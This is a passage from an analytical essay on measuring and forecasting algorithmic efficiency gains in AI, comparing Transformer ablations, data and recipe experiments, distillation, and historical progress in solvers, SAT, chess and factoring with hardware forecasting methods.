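Multiplying even these modest gains together overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the separate gains would make the modern version 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they included the switch from an LSTM, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The switch itself accounts for most of that gain, a factor of about six.

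An old component may perform worse in a modern Transformer than in the model it was designed for, because the other parts do not suit it. Testing it there would exaggerate the gain from its replacement. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T. Adding up the gains reported for separate inventions will therefore overstate total algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing an improvement tend to report larger gains than later papers that compare it with other methods.

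The 1.33 figure is uncertain. It comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes, and a direct comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7. By either estimate, improvements to the Transformer after 2017 explain very little of a 22,000-fold gain, at least in models this small.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained each design at a range of sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the equation

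loss = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent *α* determines how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The small difference between these exponents compounds as compute grows. Ten times as much compute removes about 19 percent of a modern Transformer's reducible loss and 14 percent of an LSTM's. To match the reduction a Transformer gets from ten times the compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times its own compute, since 10^(0.093/0.067) is 24. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its training compute. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is a scale-dependent improvement, and so is the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's.

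The modern Transformer's advantage over the Retro one barely changes with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the small improvements as scale-independent. But the exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, differ slightly, and extrapolated over six orders of magnitude, that difference would nearly double the modern version's advantage.

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute budget they assign to 2023. They also included a twofold gain, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised sub-networks and use a few of them for each token. The total gain over an LSTM was 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for a factor of about 1,270, or 88 percent of the total on a log scale, and everything else combined accounts for the remaining factor of 2.6.

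The total is about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, a fairly close match for two such different methods. But the experiments used less than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the curves are extrapolated at least 13,000 times beyond the data. At a gain of 3,360, an LSTM would have needed more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the Transformer, and nobody has trained an LSTM at anything like that scale.

A small error in the exponents would greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, while holding the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The statistical error in each exponent is much smaller, at most 0.001. Gundlach and colleagues are more worried about tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper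 curve.

Earlier research gives mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which Transformers also had a steeper curve than LSTMs, and another that found little difference between pure Transformers and hybrids containing LSTM parts. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho gave Gundlach and colleagues' results considerable weight but did not want to rely too heavily on one paper. Ho also noted that the importance of scale might change with scale.

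An earlier version of the paper gave a headline gain of 21,400-fold, for 2025 and a compute budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Its figure for 2023 was 6,930-fold. Moving from the 2025 budget to the 2023 budget therefore lowers the gain about threefold, and the revised experiments and fits lower it by another factor of two, to 3,360.

### Different reference algorithms, different rates

Suppose a developer trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers by the same method, using about four times as much compute each year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year. The same models show no gain relative to dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because they are always twice as efficient. The 63 percent comes entirely from larger compute budgets, which increase the advantage of an existing design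 over LSTMs.

The 0 percent figure assumes that mixture-of-experts models have the same advantage over dense models at every scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which draws on more than 300 trained models, found that this advantage also grows as a power of training compute. One mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters needed less than a seventh of the compute of its dense equivalent. If the advantage does grow with compute, the series would improve against dense Transformers too, and Gundlach and colleagues have underestimated the role of scale. Measured progress would still depend on the baseline, because the series would show none against a mixture-of-experts model of the same design.

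To forecast how much less compute it will take to reproduce today's best model next year, we need a rate of progress measured against today's methods, because a rate measured against the methods of 2012 can stay high for years even if nothing improves on current methods.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress cannot distinguish gains that are the same at every scale from gains that grow with scale. Ho and colleagues related capability (*C*) to training compute (*F*) with the equation *C* = *k* ln *F* + *q*, and assumed that progress raises *q* by the same amount for a run of any size. They acknowledge that progress might raise *k* instead. Capability would then improve more at larger compute budgets, and no single yearly factor would describe the progress. Testing this would require measuring how much capability improved at several fixed budgets, including small ones, which they left for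 future work.

A statistical model could separate the two effects if its data included small and large runs from every year. One reader made this argument in the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes's post arguing that the 22,000-fold estimate mostly reflects the growing advantage of Transformers. But the same reader conceded that compute and time rose together so closely in the actual data that the results were very noisy.

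### Old and new data, old and new models

In September 2026, a small experiment tested different datasets, which Gundlach and colleagues had not done, by combining model recipes and training data from different years. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one public dataset and one published recipe, which covered the model's design and training settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that its makers filtered with a trained classifier.

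The experimenters trained models at five budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At one budget, they tried all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset. They could not compare training losses because the models were trained on different text, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the six years and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, so about two-thirds of the progress in log units came from data. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, but the newest recipe and the newest data together improved efficiency by only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The experimenters described the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. That is true of the scores, but the combined compute savings were well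 below the product of the separate savings, as they were in the ablations.

A rate of 1.57-fold is far below the standard estimate of threefold a year. The experimenters offered several reasons:

- Some improvements may work only in larger runs or with longer texts, and their models were small.
- They used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) throughout, and they did not count savings in the cost of running a model.
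- Their choice of one recipe and one dataset per year affects the result, and harder tests, such as programming, might reward quite different data.
- Most of the datasets were selections from the same archive of web pages. They left out text written by paid experts and most text generated by AI.

Progress was also uneven. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 dataset, did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, from 2019, probably because the Pile's scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code helped little on these tests. The order might have been reversed on different tests.

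Data appears to matter in larger runs too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites comparisons by Nvidia, which trained 8-billion-parameter models on three different datasets, using a trillion tokens from one dataset for each run. Each run takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP, several thousand times the largest budget in the September experiment. Average scores on ten tests were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. The gap of about seven points between the best and worst datasets was larger than the gain from the new model component tested in the paper.

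Nvidia's dataset may have scored highest partly because it includes rewritten versions of web pages. In earlier experiments in the same series, a model often could not answer a question about a fact after training on 100 identically worded statements of it, but could after training on the same fact in varied wording.

### The case for data

Ho credits Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, with the strongest argument for data as a source of the gains. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often AI-generated text that targets the tasks they want models to do. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. This is good evidence that developers find better data valuable, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

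Byrnes guessed that the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 could be split into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that runs the chips more efficiently and 8 from better data. Byrnes did not measure these factors but chose them to show that such a breakdown was plausible. Byrnes also guessed that improvements to the core algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, amount to a gain of less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year.

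A reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only about six innovations, when recent models contain more than 40. One of these, an optimizer called Muon, might double efficiency by itself. A member of the research team replied that the paper covers progress only up to the first half of 2023, before most of those innovations. This reply is fair, but it means the ablations provide little evidence about progress since then.

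The same reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two public families of models from 2023 to reach a given score on a common-sense test, and saw this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books as theirs. Nobody outside DeepMind can tell which explanation is right without retraining the models, and the same is true of most comparisons between companies.

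The explanation also depends on how performance is measured. The 22,000-fold estimate uses loss on fixed collections of text, which Byrnes argues better training data improves only slightly. Better data can raise scores on question-answering tests much more. Scale dependence is therefore the better explanation for gains measured by loss, while data may account for much of the faster progress in studies that use test scores. Ho accepts that both matter but is not convinced that either fully explains the measured gains. Scale dependence, for example, poorly explains progress in the year before Ho's review, when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute.

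### Distillation and uncounted compute

Epoch AI describes an early case of distillation, in which a small model called DistilBERT learned from the outputs of Google's BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capability with 40 percent fewer parameters, and its training used only 3 percent as much compute. Comparing the two training runs would therefore show an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold. But DistilBERT needed BERT's outputs, so the first developer to reach that capability this way would have had to train both models, using 103 percent of BERT's training compute.

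Distillation does save compute for everyone who comes later, but it does not by itself produce a model better than the best available teacher.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found a similar contrast among 809 language models released from late 2022 to early 2025. They related each model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning to its training compute, its developer and its release period. Training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the top models. Below the frontier, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, or about 3.4-fold a year.

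Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Specialisation, fine-tuning and distillation could all contribute to this gap, but the regression cannot separate their effects. It also assumes that extra compute has the same effect in every period, so it would miss a change in slope like the one between LSTMs and Transformers. The share at the frontier depends on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published.

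Byrnes thinks that distillation is also the main reason why the cost of running a model of given quality has fallen about threefold a year. A reader objected that inventing distillation should produce a single jump in efficiency, not a trend, because once every small model is distilled, small models should improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that improving at that rate is enough to produce a trend. When the large model used as the teacher gets better, a student of the same size gets better too, so a smaller student can match last year's quality. The reader accepted this for students of a fixed size. On this account, falling prices depend on continued progress by the largest models, because without it small models would soon have no better teachers to learn from.

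### Trends in time and trends in compute

If most of the measured gain came from scale-dependent improvements, extrapolating it by calendar date assumes that compute will keep growing as fast as before. In the example of 63 percent a year, compute grows about 4.2-fold annually. If compute grew by only 50 percent a year, the same relationship would give an annual gain of about 15 percent, and with no growth in compute, there would be no further gain.

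The research organisation Forethought works through a similar case in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using the earlier version's 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025. If every training run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which developers can do only once. A forecaster who starts from today's Transformers would have to exclude the gain from that switch, which would leave very little.

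Some progress at small scale has nevertheless been fast. The record training time in the NanoGPT speedrun fell 31-fold in under two years on the same chips, and scale dependence cannot explain the gain because the model is small. Participants may have found the easiest improvements first, and a contest with one fixed target encourages them to specialise. Even so, a gain this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms for small models have almost stopped improving.

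When a few large steps supply most of the gain, past progress also gives little basis for estimating a rate. Gundlach and colleagues found two such steps in the 11 years to 2023. If large steps arrive at random at a constant average rate, two in 11 years is consistent with an average of anywhere from one every 45 years to one every 18 months (a 95 percent interval). More yearly data points do not narrow this range, because the smooth growth between steps came from budgets. The size of the steps is equally uncertain, since the Transformer was about six times as efficient as its predecessor in small experiments and perhaps hundreds of times as efficient in large runs.

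Compute may also affect which improvements researchers find. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. The Chinchilla correction fits this pattern, because its benefit was almost undetectable at 10²⁰ FLOP. Forethought concludes that future progress at constant compute may be slow, because past progress at constant compute was slower than the usual estimates suggest. But it also concludes that larger runs may reveal improvements unlike any in the past, which would make the historical rate a poor guide in either direction.

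### The limits of filtering a fixed stock of text

Gains from filtering, by contrast, may shrink as compute grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared about 670 million tokens of unfiltered text from Common Crawl, the web archive from which most public datasets come, with five filtered versions. The strictest filter kept only 2.1 percent of the text. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best once models had at least 330 million parameters and had trained on it enough times.

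A large model seems able to learn something from poor text without being harmed by the rubbish. Adding documents with shuffled words even improved the larger models' results. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. One widely used filtered dataset keeps about 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule recommends roughly 20 trillion for a model with a trillion parameters. Developers can repeat the text, but the benefit diminishes after about four passes.

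Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is thousands of times more compute than any developer has used, and the prediction is a long extrapolation from experiments with samples of up to 10 billion tokens. For now, filtering still saves compute. But the 12-fold gain from data between 2019 and 2025 may not repeat, because much of it came from choosing better parts of the same archive, and it was measured in small models, which benefit most from careful selection. Further gains will depend more on new text from experts and AI systems, and the September experiment did not measure how much compute either kind of text saves.

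## Applying the hardware forecasting test to algorithms

Farmer and Lafond could score thousands of hardware forecasts because they had yearly costs for the same products, sometimes over several decades. Records of AI efficiency are much shorter, but people have been speeding up other kinds of software since the 1950s, and some of the old programs still run. Running old and new versions on the same computer measures software progress alone.

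### Solvers on fixed hardware

A linear program is a planning problem, such as finding the cheapest way to run a refinery, in which all the costs and limits are simple sums. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities, such as how many ships to send, must also be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Companies sell software called solvers for both kinds.

Between 1988 and 2004, the commercial solver CPLEX became about 3,300 times faster on average at solving linear programs on the same hardware, according to Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). Computers became about 1,600 times faster over the same period. Bixby reports that the standard algorithms essentially stopped improving after 2004.

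That is enough for a crude hindcast. A 3,300-fold gain in 16 years is 0.51 natural log units a year, so a forecaster extrapolating that rate in 2004 would have predicted another 57-fold gain by 2012. If there was no gain, the forecast was wrong by 4.05 log units. With the volatility typical of hardware that improves this fast, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives the forecast error a standard deviation of 1.9 log units, so an error of 4.05 would fall just outside the 95 percent range.

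Bixby may have been slightly too pessimistic. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best solvers from the start and end of that period and found that linear programming algorithms had become about nine times faster, a gain of 12 percent a year. At that pace, the gain from 2004 to 2012 would have been 2.5-fold, and the forecast would still have been 23 times too high. Experts had made the opposite error in the mid-1980s, when they generally thought linear programming software had matured, just before it became thousands of times faster.

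Solvers for mixed-integer programs kept improving, but unevenly. In 2007, Bixby ran twelve CPLEX releases, dating from 1991 to 2007, on 1,892 real problems using identical machines. Multiplying the average gains between successive releases gave a total gain of over 29,000-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Two of the eleven steps, nearly 5.5-fold in 1994 and over 10-fold in 1998, made up 39 percent of the total in log units. The 1998 step came from some 30 years of published theory that commercial solvers had barely used. Someone who knew that literature might have expected a jump, but could not have predicted its timing from the earlier releases.

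Later figures look steadier only when measured per release rather than per year. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) lists the gains from six successive releases of Gurobi, a newer solver: 2.4, 2.2, 1.3, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.4. In log units they average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.26, which resembles the yearly record of transistors. But the first two gains, 5.1-fold together, took 11 months, while the other four, 7.6-fold together, took about five years, so progress per year fell to roughly a quarter of its initial rate.

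Gains can also almost vanish from one release to the next. *Enabling Research through the SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2023) reports that version 8.0 of the open-source solver SCIP was 17 percent faster than version 7.0 on mixed-integer programs. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) reports that the next version was only about 1 percent faster, partly because bug fixes slowed it down.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the source of OpenAI's AlexNet estimate, nevertheless describes the long-run trend for mixed-integer programs as surprisingly consistent, with speed doubling every 13 months for 21 years. It attributes part of the smoothness to averaging over many problems of varying difficulty. For nine single problems reported by Koch and colleagues, however, the combined speedup from hardware and software ranged from 33-fold to 43,725-fold. The OpenAI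 paper also notes that Bixby, as Gurobi's chief executive, had an incentive to show large gains.

### Two rates for the same software

Researchers disagree about how fast solvers improved, even with every old program available. Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of the CPLEX releases that Bixby had tested and found a gain of only 67.9-fold. That is 30 percent a year over 16 years, compared with 90 percent by Bixby's method.

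Much of the gap probably comes from problems that the old release could not solve. With a 30,000-second limit, the 1991 release solved 15 percent of the problems and the 2007 release solved 67 percent. A problem that would have taken the old release ten years counts as only 30,000 seconds in a direct comparison. Bixby instead compared each release with the next, leaving out the problems that neither could solve.

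Koch and colleagues showed how much the time limit and the treatment of unsolved problems can change the measured speedup. They found a 37-fold speedup with a one-hour limit and a 335-fold speedup with a 24-hour limit. When they counted each unsolved problem as taking 100 times the 24-hour limit, the speedup rose to 8,125-fold. They preferred to report speed and solvability separately. On problems that both old and new solvers could finish, the algorithms had become about 50 times faster. In a standard set of 240, 62 percent of the problems could be solved within a day only by the new solvers.

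Other summaries are just as broad. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total speedup since the early 2000s, including hardware, at three to six orders of magnitude. Koch and colleagues' combined 1,000-fold figure is at the bottom of that range. AI researchers have the same difficulty with hard accuracy thresholds, and they usually can't rerun the old systems.

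### Contests and chess ratings

Contests avoid one source of bias, because the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows how much progress there will be. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) used contest results where possible. One of its domains was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

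Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that SAT contests had used twice, two years apart. Between 2007 and 2009, solving times fell by an average of 13 percent a year. Between 2009 and 2011, they fell by 36 percent a year, and Grace doubts that newer computers explain the difference. Results for individual problems were spread almost evenly between no speedup and almost instant solution, though a few problems took two to ten times longer than before.

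A retrospective collection contains much larger jumps. The time to solve one benchmark fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 in 1996, a 16,000-fold gain, and then to 0.01 in 2001, a further 11-fold gain. The collector chose these benchmarks to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware was used. The irregular gains added up over two decades. Ho and colleagues cite a test in which 2019 SAT solvers running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as early-2000s solvers running on 2019 hardware.

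Computer chess has a smoother long-term record. From 1985 to 2007, the rating of the best program rose by about 50 Elo points a year. (A player with a 50-point advantage should win about 57 percent of the points in a match.) Grace very roughly estimates that half of this gain came from hardware. But on a rating list that holds hardware constant, virtually all the progress from 2006 to 2013 came in one jump, when a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. On a second list, that jump coincided with a switch to faster computers. On a third, all the top ratings fell by around 200 points at the start of 2012, apparently because the list had changed its methods.

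Grace concluded that progress in the six domains was mostly incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years, and that algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. That describes chess before 2007 well and SAT less well. Grace also warned that fields where people report progress may be improving unusually fast, and that things that are easy to measure may improve faster than the things people care about.

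### Algorithm families that stopped improving

A broader survey shows how unusual the solvers were. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the families of algorithms that exactly solve 113 problems from 57 textbooks. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input, *n*, than that of earlier algorithms. For example, an algorithm that needs about *n*² steps is slower on large enough inputs than one that needs about *n*.

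The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved by an average of more than 1,000 percent a year. The rates depend on the size of the input:

| Input size (*n*) | Median family's improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
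| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

These yearly averages don't show long periods without change. If one discovery in 60 years makes an algorithm a million times faster, the average improvement is 26 percent a year, even though the algorithm didn't improve in 59 of those years. In 1971, Donald Knuth replaced an exponentially slow method for building the most efficient search tree with a practical one. Two other researchers greatly improved on his method the same year, and half a century later their algorithm was still the best exact one.

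Farmer and Lafond's procedure fails on a series like this. Five years without a change give zero drift and zero volatility, so the forecast is "no change" with no margin of error. If someone then finds a better algorithm, the error can't be expressed in standard deviations, because the standard deviation is zero. A forecaster could instead estimate the chance of a jump. Sherry and Thompson found that between 1940 and 2019, an algorithm that needed about *n*² steps had a 0.5 percent chance each year of being replaced by one that needed about *n*, or about one chance in 20 over a decade. This probability may not be stable. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families known by then, and the share fell in later decades.

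The comparison with AI has limits. Some textbook algorithms stopped improving because they had reached a mathematical optimum, but no such optimum is known for training a language model. Sherry and Thompson also excluded approximate methods and did not measure gains from better engineering, both of which matter a great deal in AI.

### The factoring records of September 2026

Factoring a large number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. The security of RSA encryption depends on how hard this is, so researchers have kept public records for decades. Grace found that the largest number factored had grown from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or by 5.5 digits a year. But the computing time used to set each record had grown about 10,000-fold since 1990, and Grace could not tell how much of that growth came from better hardware.

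In February 2020, the record reached 250 digits, or 829 bits (binary digits), and stayed there for six and a half years. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 digits (862 bits), according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a challenge number with 270 digits (896 bits) on September 19. The same article reports that both used AI coding agents. Lu used Cognition's Devin, and Weis used Anthropic's Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines.

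At 5.5 digits a year, the record would have reached about 286 digits by then. That is 36 digits more than the actual record at the end of August, 26 more than Lu's record and 16 more than Weis's.

To judge how much of the advance was algorithmic, we first need to know how much harder the new numbers were. For the number field sieve, the best published method for ordinary computers, the work is roughly proportional to

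exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

where *N* is the number to factor. The formula implies that 862 bits take 2.6 times as much work as 829 bits, and that 896 bits take 6.7 times as much. *New RSA number factored* gives an absolute figure for the first of these, rating an 862-bit RSA key as about as secure as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher.

If hardware doubled its price-performance every two years, a dollar bought 9.7 times as much computing in September 2026 as in February 2020. That increase would cover the extra work for either number without better mathematics. Software still mattered, because the agents had to adapt the existing code to run on GPUs. A forecaster could reasonably count the gain from moving to GPUs as hardware progress or software progress, but it was a one-time gain.

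Records also depend on who decides to try. *Integer factorization records* reports that a large group used a Cray supercomputer to factor a 155-digit number in 1999, and that a team at the University of Bonn factored a 158-digit number in 2002 with about 25 PCs. Some records do reflect real algorithmic advances. The number field sieve set a 130-digit record in only a fraction of the computer time that an older method had needed for 129 digits. But readers cannot identify such an advance from the size of a record unless someone also reports the computing work behind it. The long pause after 2020 is therefore weak evidence that factoring software had stopped improving, and the records Lu and Weis set are weak evidence of a breakthrough.

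### What a hindcast for AI would need

To hindcast AI efficiency properly, researchers would need to know the least compute required each year to reach one fixed target with that year's best methods. The AlexNet experiments came close, but they have few data points and end in 2019. The NanoGPT speedrun has a fixed target and fixed chips, but it covers less than two years and one small model. Most other estimates compare models that differ in size, data and developer, and researchers replace the tests as they become too easy. Researchers can use such data to estimate an average rate for a whole period, but not a reliable change for each year.

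Even a perfect series of yearly values from 2012 to 2023 would allow only 21 hindcasts with Farmer and Lafond's five-year window, compared with 8,212 for hardware. Most of the 21 would overlap, and all of them would cover a single technology.

The standard estimate of threefold a year comes from a fit to all the years at once. Ho and colleagues tested it by cross-validation, leaving out individual models rather than later years. Holding out later years would have meant fitting the equation to models up to, say, 2019 and scoring it on those from 2020 to 2023.

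Cross-validation is a weaker test because the fit can include models from both before and after the one left out. If progress had slowed sharply in 2020, the equation would already reflect it. In linear programming, for example, anyone could have estimated the 1996 speed fairly well from the 1994 and 1998 speeds, but this would not have helped them predict that progress would stall after 2004.

An equation can also predict a model's loss well but get the rate of progress wrong, because model size and training data account for much of the loss. Ho and colleagues' ten best equations performed about equally well, but together they left the halving time very uncertain. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which error bars based on a forecasting model's fit to past data were too narrow.

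### A five-year forecast with a borrowed volatility

The hardware method can still produce a forecast for AI if we estimate the missing volatility from hardware and other technologies. Suppose the compute needed for a given result has fallen threefold a year, an estimate based on 11 yearly changes, and that AI algorithms follow the same relationship between speed of improvement and volatility as those technologies.

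1. A threefold gain is 1.10 log units a year, or 5.49 over five years. The median forecast is a gain of 3⁵, or 243-fold.
2. The straight-line relation gives a volatility of 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.10, or about 0.855.
3. With 11 yearly changes and a five-year horizon, the horizon and sample terms are 5 + 25/11 = 7.27. Allowing for shocks that carry over (*θ* = 0.63) raises this to 12.3.
4. The expected squared error is 0.855² × 12.3, or 9.0, so one standard deviation is 3.0 log units, a factor of about 20.

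The gain therefore has about a two-in-three chance of being between 12-fold and 4,900-fold. For transistors, one standard deviation over five years was a factor of only about 2. But the predicted gain is 1.8 standard deviations for algorithms and 1.9 for memory chips, so those two forecasts are about equally precise relative to the change they predict.

Nobody has measured the yearly volatility of AI algorithms, so the factor of 20 rests on the assumption that they behave like the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data. None of those technologies improved by as much as 1.10 log units a year. The closest is DNA sequencing, with a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. The same calculation for sequencing gives a median gain of 67-fold in five years and a standard deviation of a factor of 18.

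Other assumptions are about as defensible and give quite different errors for the same 243-fold forecast:

| Assumption | Yearly volatility | One standard deviation after five years |
|---|---|---|
| As erratic for its speed as DNA sequencing | 1.09 | factor of 45 |
| Straight-line relation | 0.86 | factor of 20 |
| Straight-line relation, no carried-over shocks | 0.86 | factor of 10 |
| Farmer and Lafond's logarithmic relation | 0.54 | factor of 7 |
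| As steady for its speed as Gurobi, treating releases as years | 0.46 | factor of 5 |

The random walk also gives about a 3 percent chance that efficiency will be lower in five years than it is today. This is wrong for any algorithm, because developers who know an efficient training method can keep using it, whereas the price of a solar module can rise. The errors should therefore be lopsided, with stagnation as the worst likely outcome.

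### Doubt about the present rate

All of this assumes that the threefold rate is roughly correct, but Ho's 80 percent interval for the current rate runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. Over five years at a constant rate, with no yearly noise, twofold a year gives a 32-fold gain, while fiftyfold a year gives a gain of about 310 million-fold, roughly 10 million times as large.

By comparison, the 80 percent range around the 243-fold forecast runs from about 5-fold to 11,000-fold, a ratio of about 2,200. In log units, uncertainty about the present rate produces a range twice as wide as the hardware formula does. Replacing the standard estimate of threefold a year with Ho's best guess of tenfold raises the median forecast from 243-fold to 100,000-fold, a change of two standard deviations.

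The hardware formula does allow for some error in the rate. With 11 yearly changes and the borrowed volatility, it implies an 80 percent range of roughly 2-fold to 5-fold a year. This range assumes that the measurements of those changes are correct and that the only error in the average comes from lucky or unlucky years.

If we treat Ho's interval as a normal distribution in log units, uncertainty about the rate accounts for about 86 percent of the expected squared error over five years, and future shocks account for the rest. The share from rate uncertainty falls to 59 percent if we use 1.77, the higher volatility that the hardware relation implies for a tenfold rate. The error from rate uncertainty also grows faster with the forecast horizon than the error from shocks.

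Better measurement could make forecasts of AI algorithms much more accurate, whereas better records could have done little for transistor forecasts, because most of the uncertainty there came from future shocks. Researchers could train models with each year's methods on the same chips and to the same targets, much as Bixby reran old solvers. They would still have to decide how to score old methods that could not reach a target. That choice probably explains much of the gap between estimates of 30 and 90 percent a year for the same CPLEX releases.

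## Whether experience curves fit algorithmic progress

An experience curve lets a forecaster account for expected changes in AI companies' research budgets, while a time trend gives the same forecast whether those budgets double or halve. For manufactured goods, experience curves have been only slightly more accurate than time trends, because production has usually grown steadily. The inputs to AI research have also grown steadily, so it is hard to tell from past data which input drives progress.

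### Wright's law and its tests

Written as a formula, Wright's law is

log cost = *y*₀ + *ωx*

where *x* is the natural logarithm of cumulative production and *ω* is the experience exponent, which is negative when costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^*ω*. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated an exponent of −0.38. Since 2^(−0.38) is 0.77, each doubling cuts the cost by 23 percent. To make forecasts, they applied the law to yearly changes, so that each year's change in log cost is *ω* times the change in *x*, plus a random shock. As with the random walk, the forecast starts from the last observed cost.

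In Nagy and colleagues' hindcasts for 62 technologies, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the general Moore's law was nearly as accurate, with the gap growing only slightly at long horizons. They also tried a formula that relates cost to the current year's production instead of cumulative production. It was worse at short horizons but not much worse overall, which suggests that part of the fall in costs comes from larger-scale production, not from learning. The size of the errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

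Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison using Farmer and Lafond's hindcasting procedure and 51 of their 53 products. They dropped DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. Wright's law had slightly smaller errors at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to score.

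Even this small advantage depends on information a real forecaster would not have, because both teams used the actual production figures for the years they were forecasting. Suppose a forecaster expects cumulative solar production to grow by 0.32 log units a year, as in the past, but it grows by only 0.22. After ten years, the cost would be 0.38 log units, or 46 percent, above the forecast, even if Wright's law held exactly.

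Wright's law does not give the growth rate of production, so researchers usually choose scenarios for it. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, forecasts that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3 percent a year. It also includes scenarios with slower and faster growth.

### Why the two laws make the same forecast

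Suppose the logarithm of cumulative production rises by the same amount every year. Under Wright's law, log cost then changes by *ω* times that amount every year, and a constant yearly change in log cost is the general Moore's law. The drift is

*μ* = *ω* × yearly growth of log cumulative production

A 1979 paper by Sahal first pointed this out. Lafond and colleagues tested the relationship by estimating the three quantities separately:

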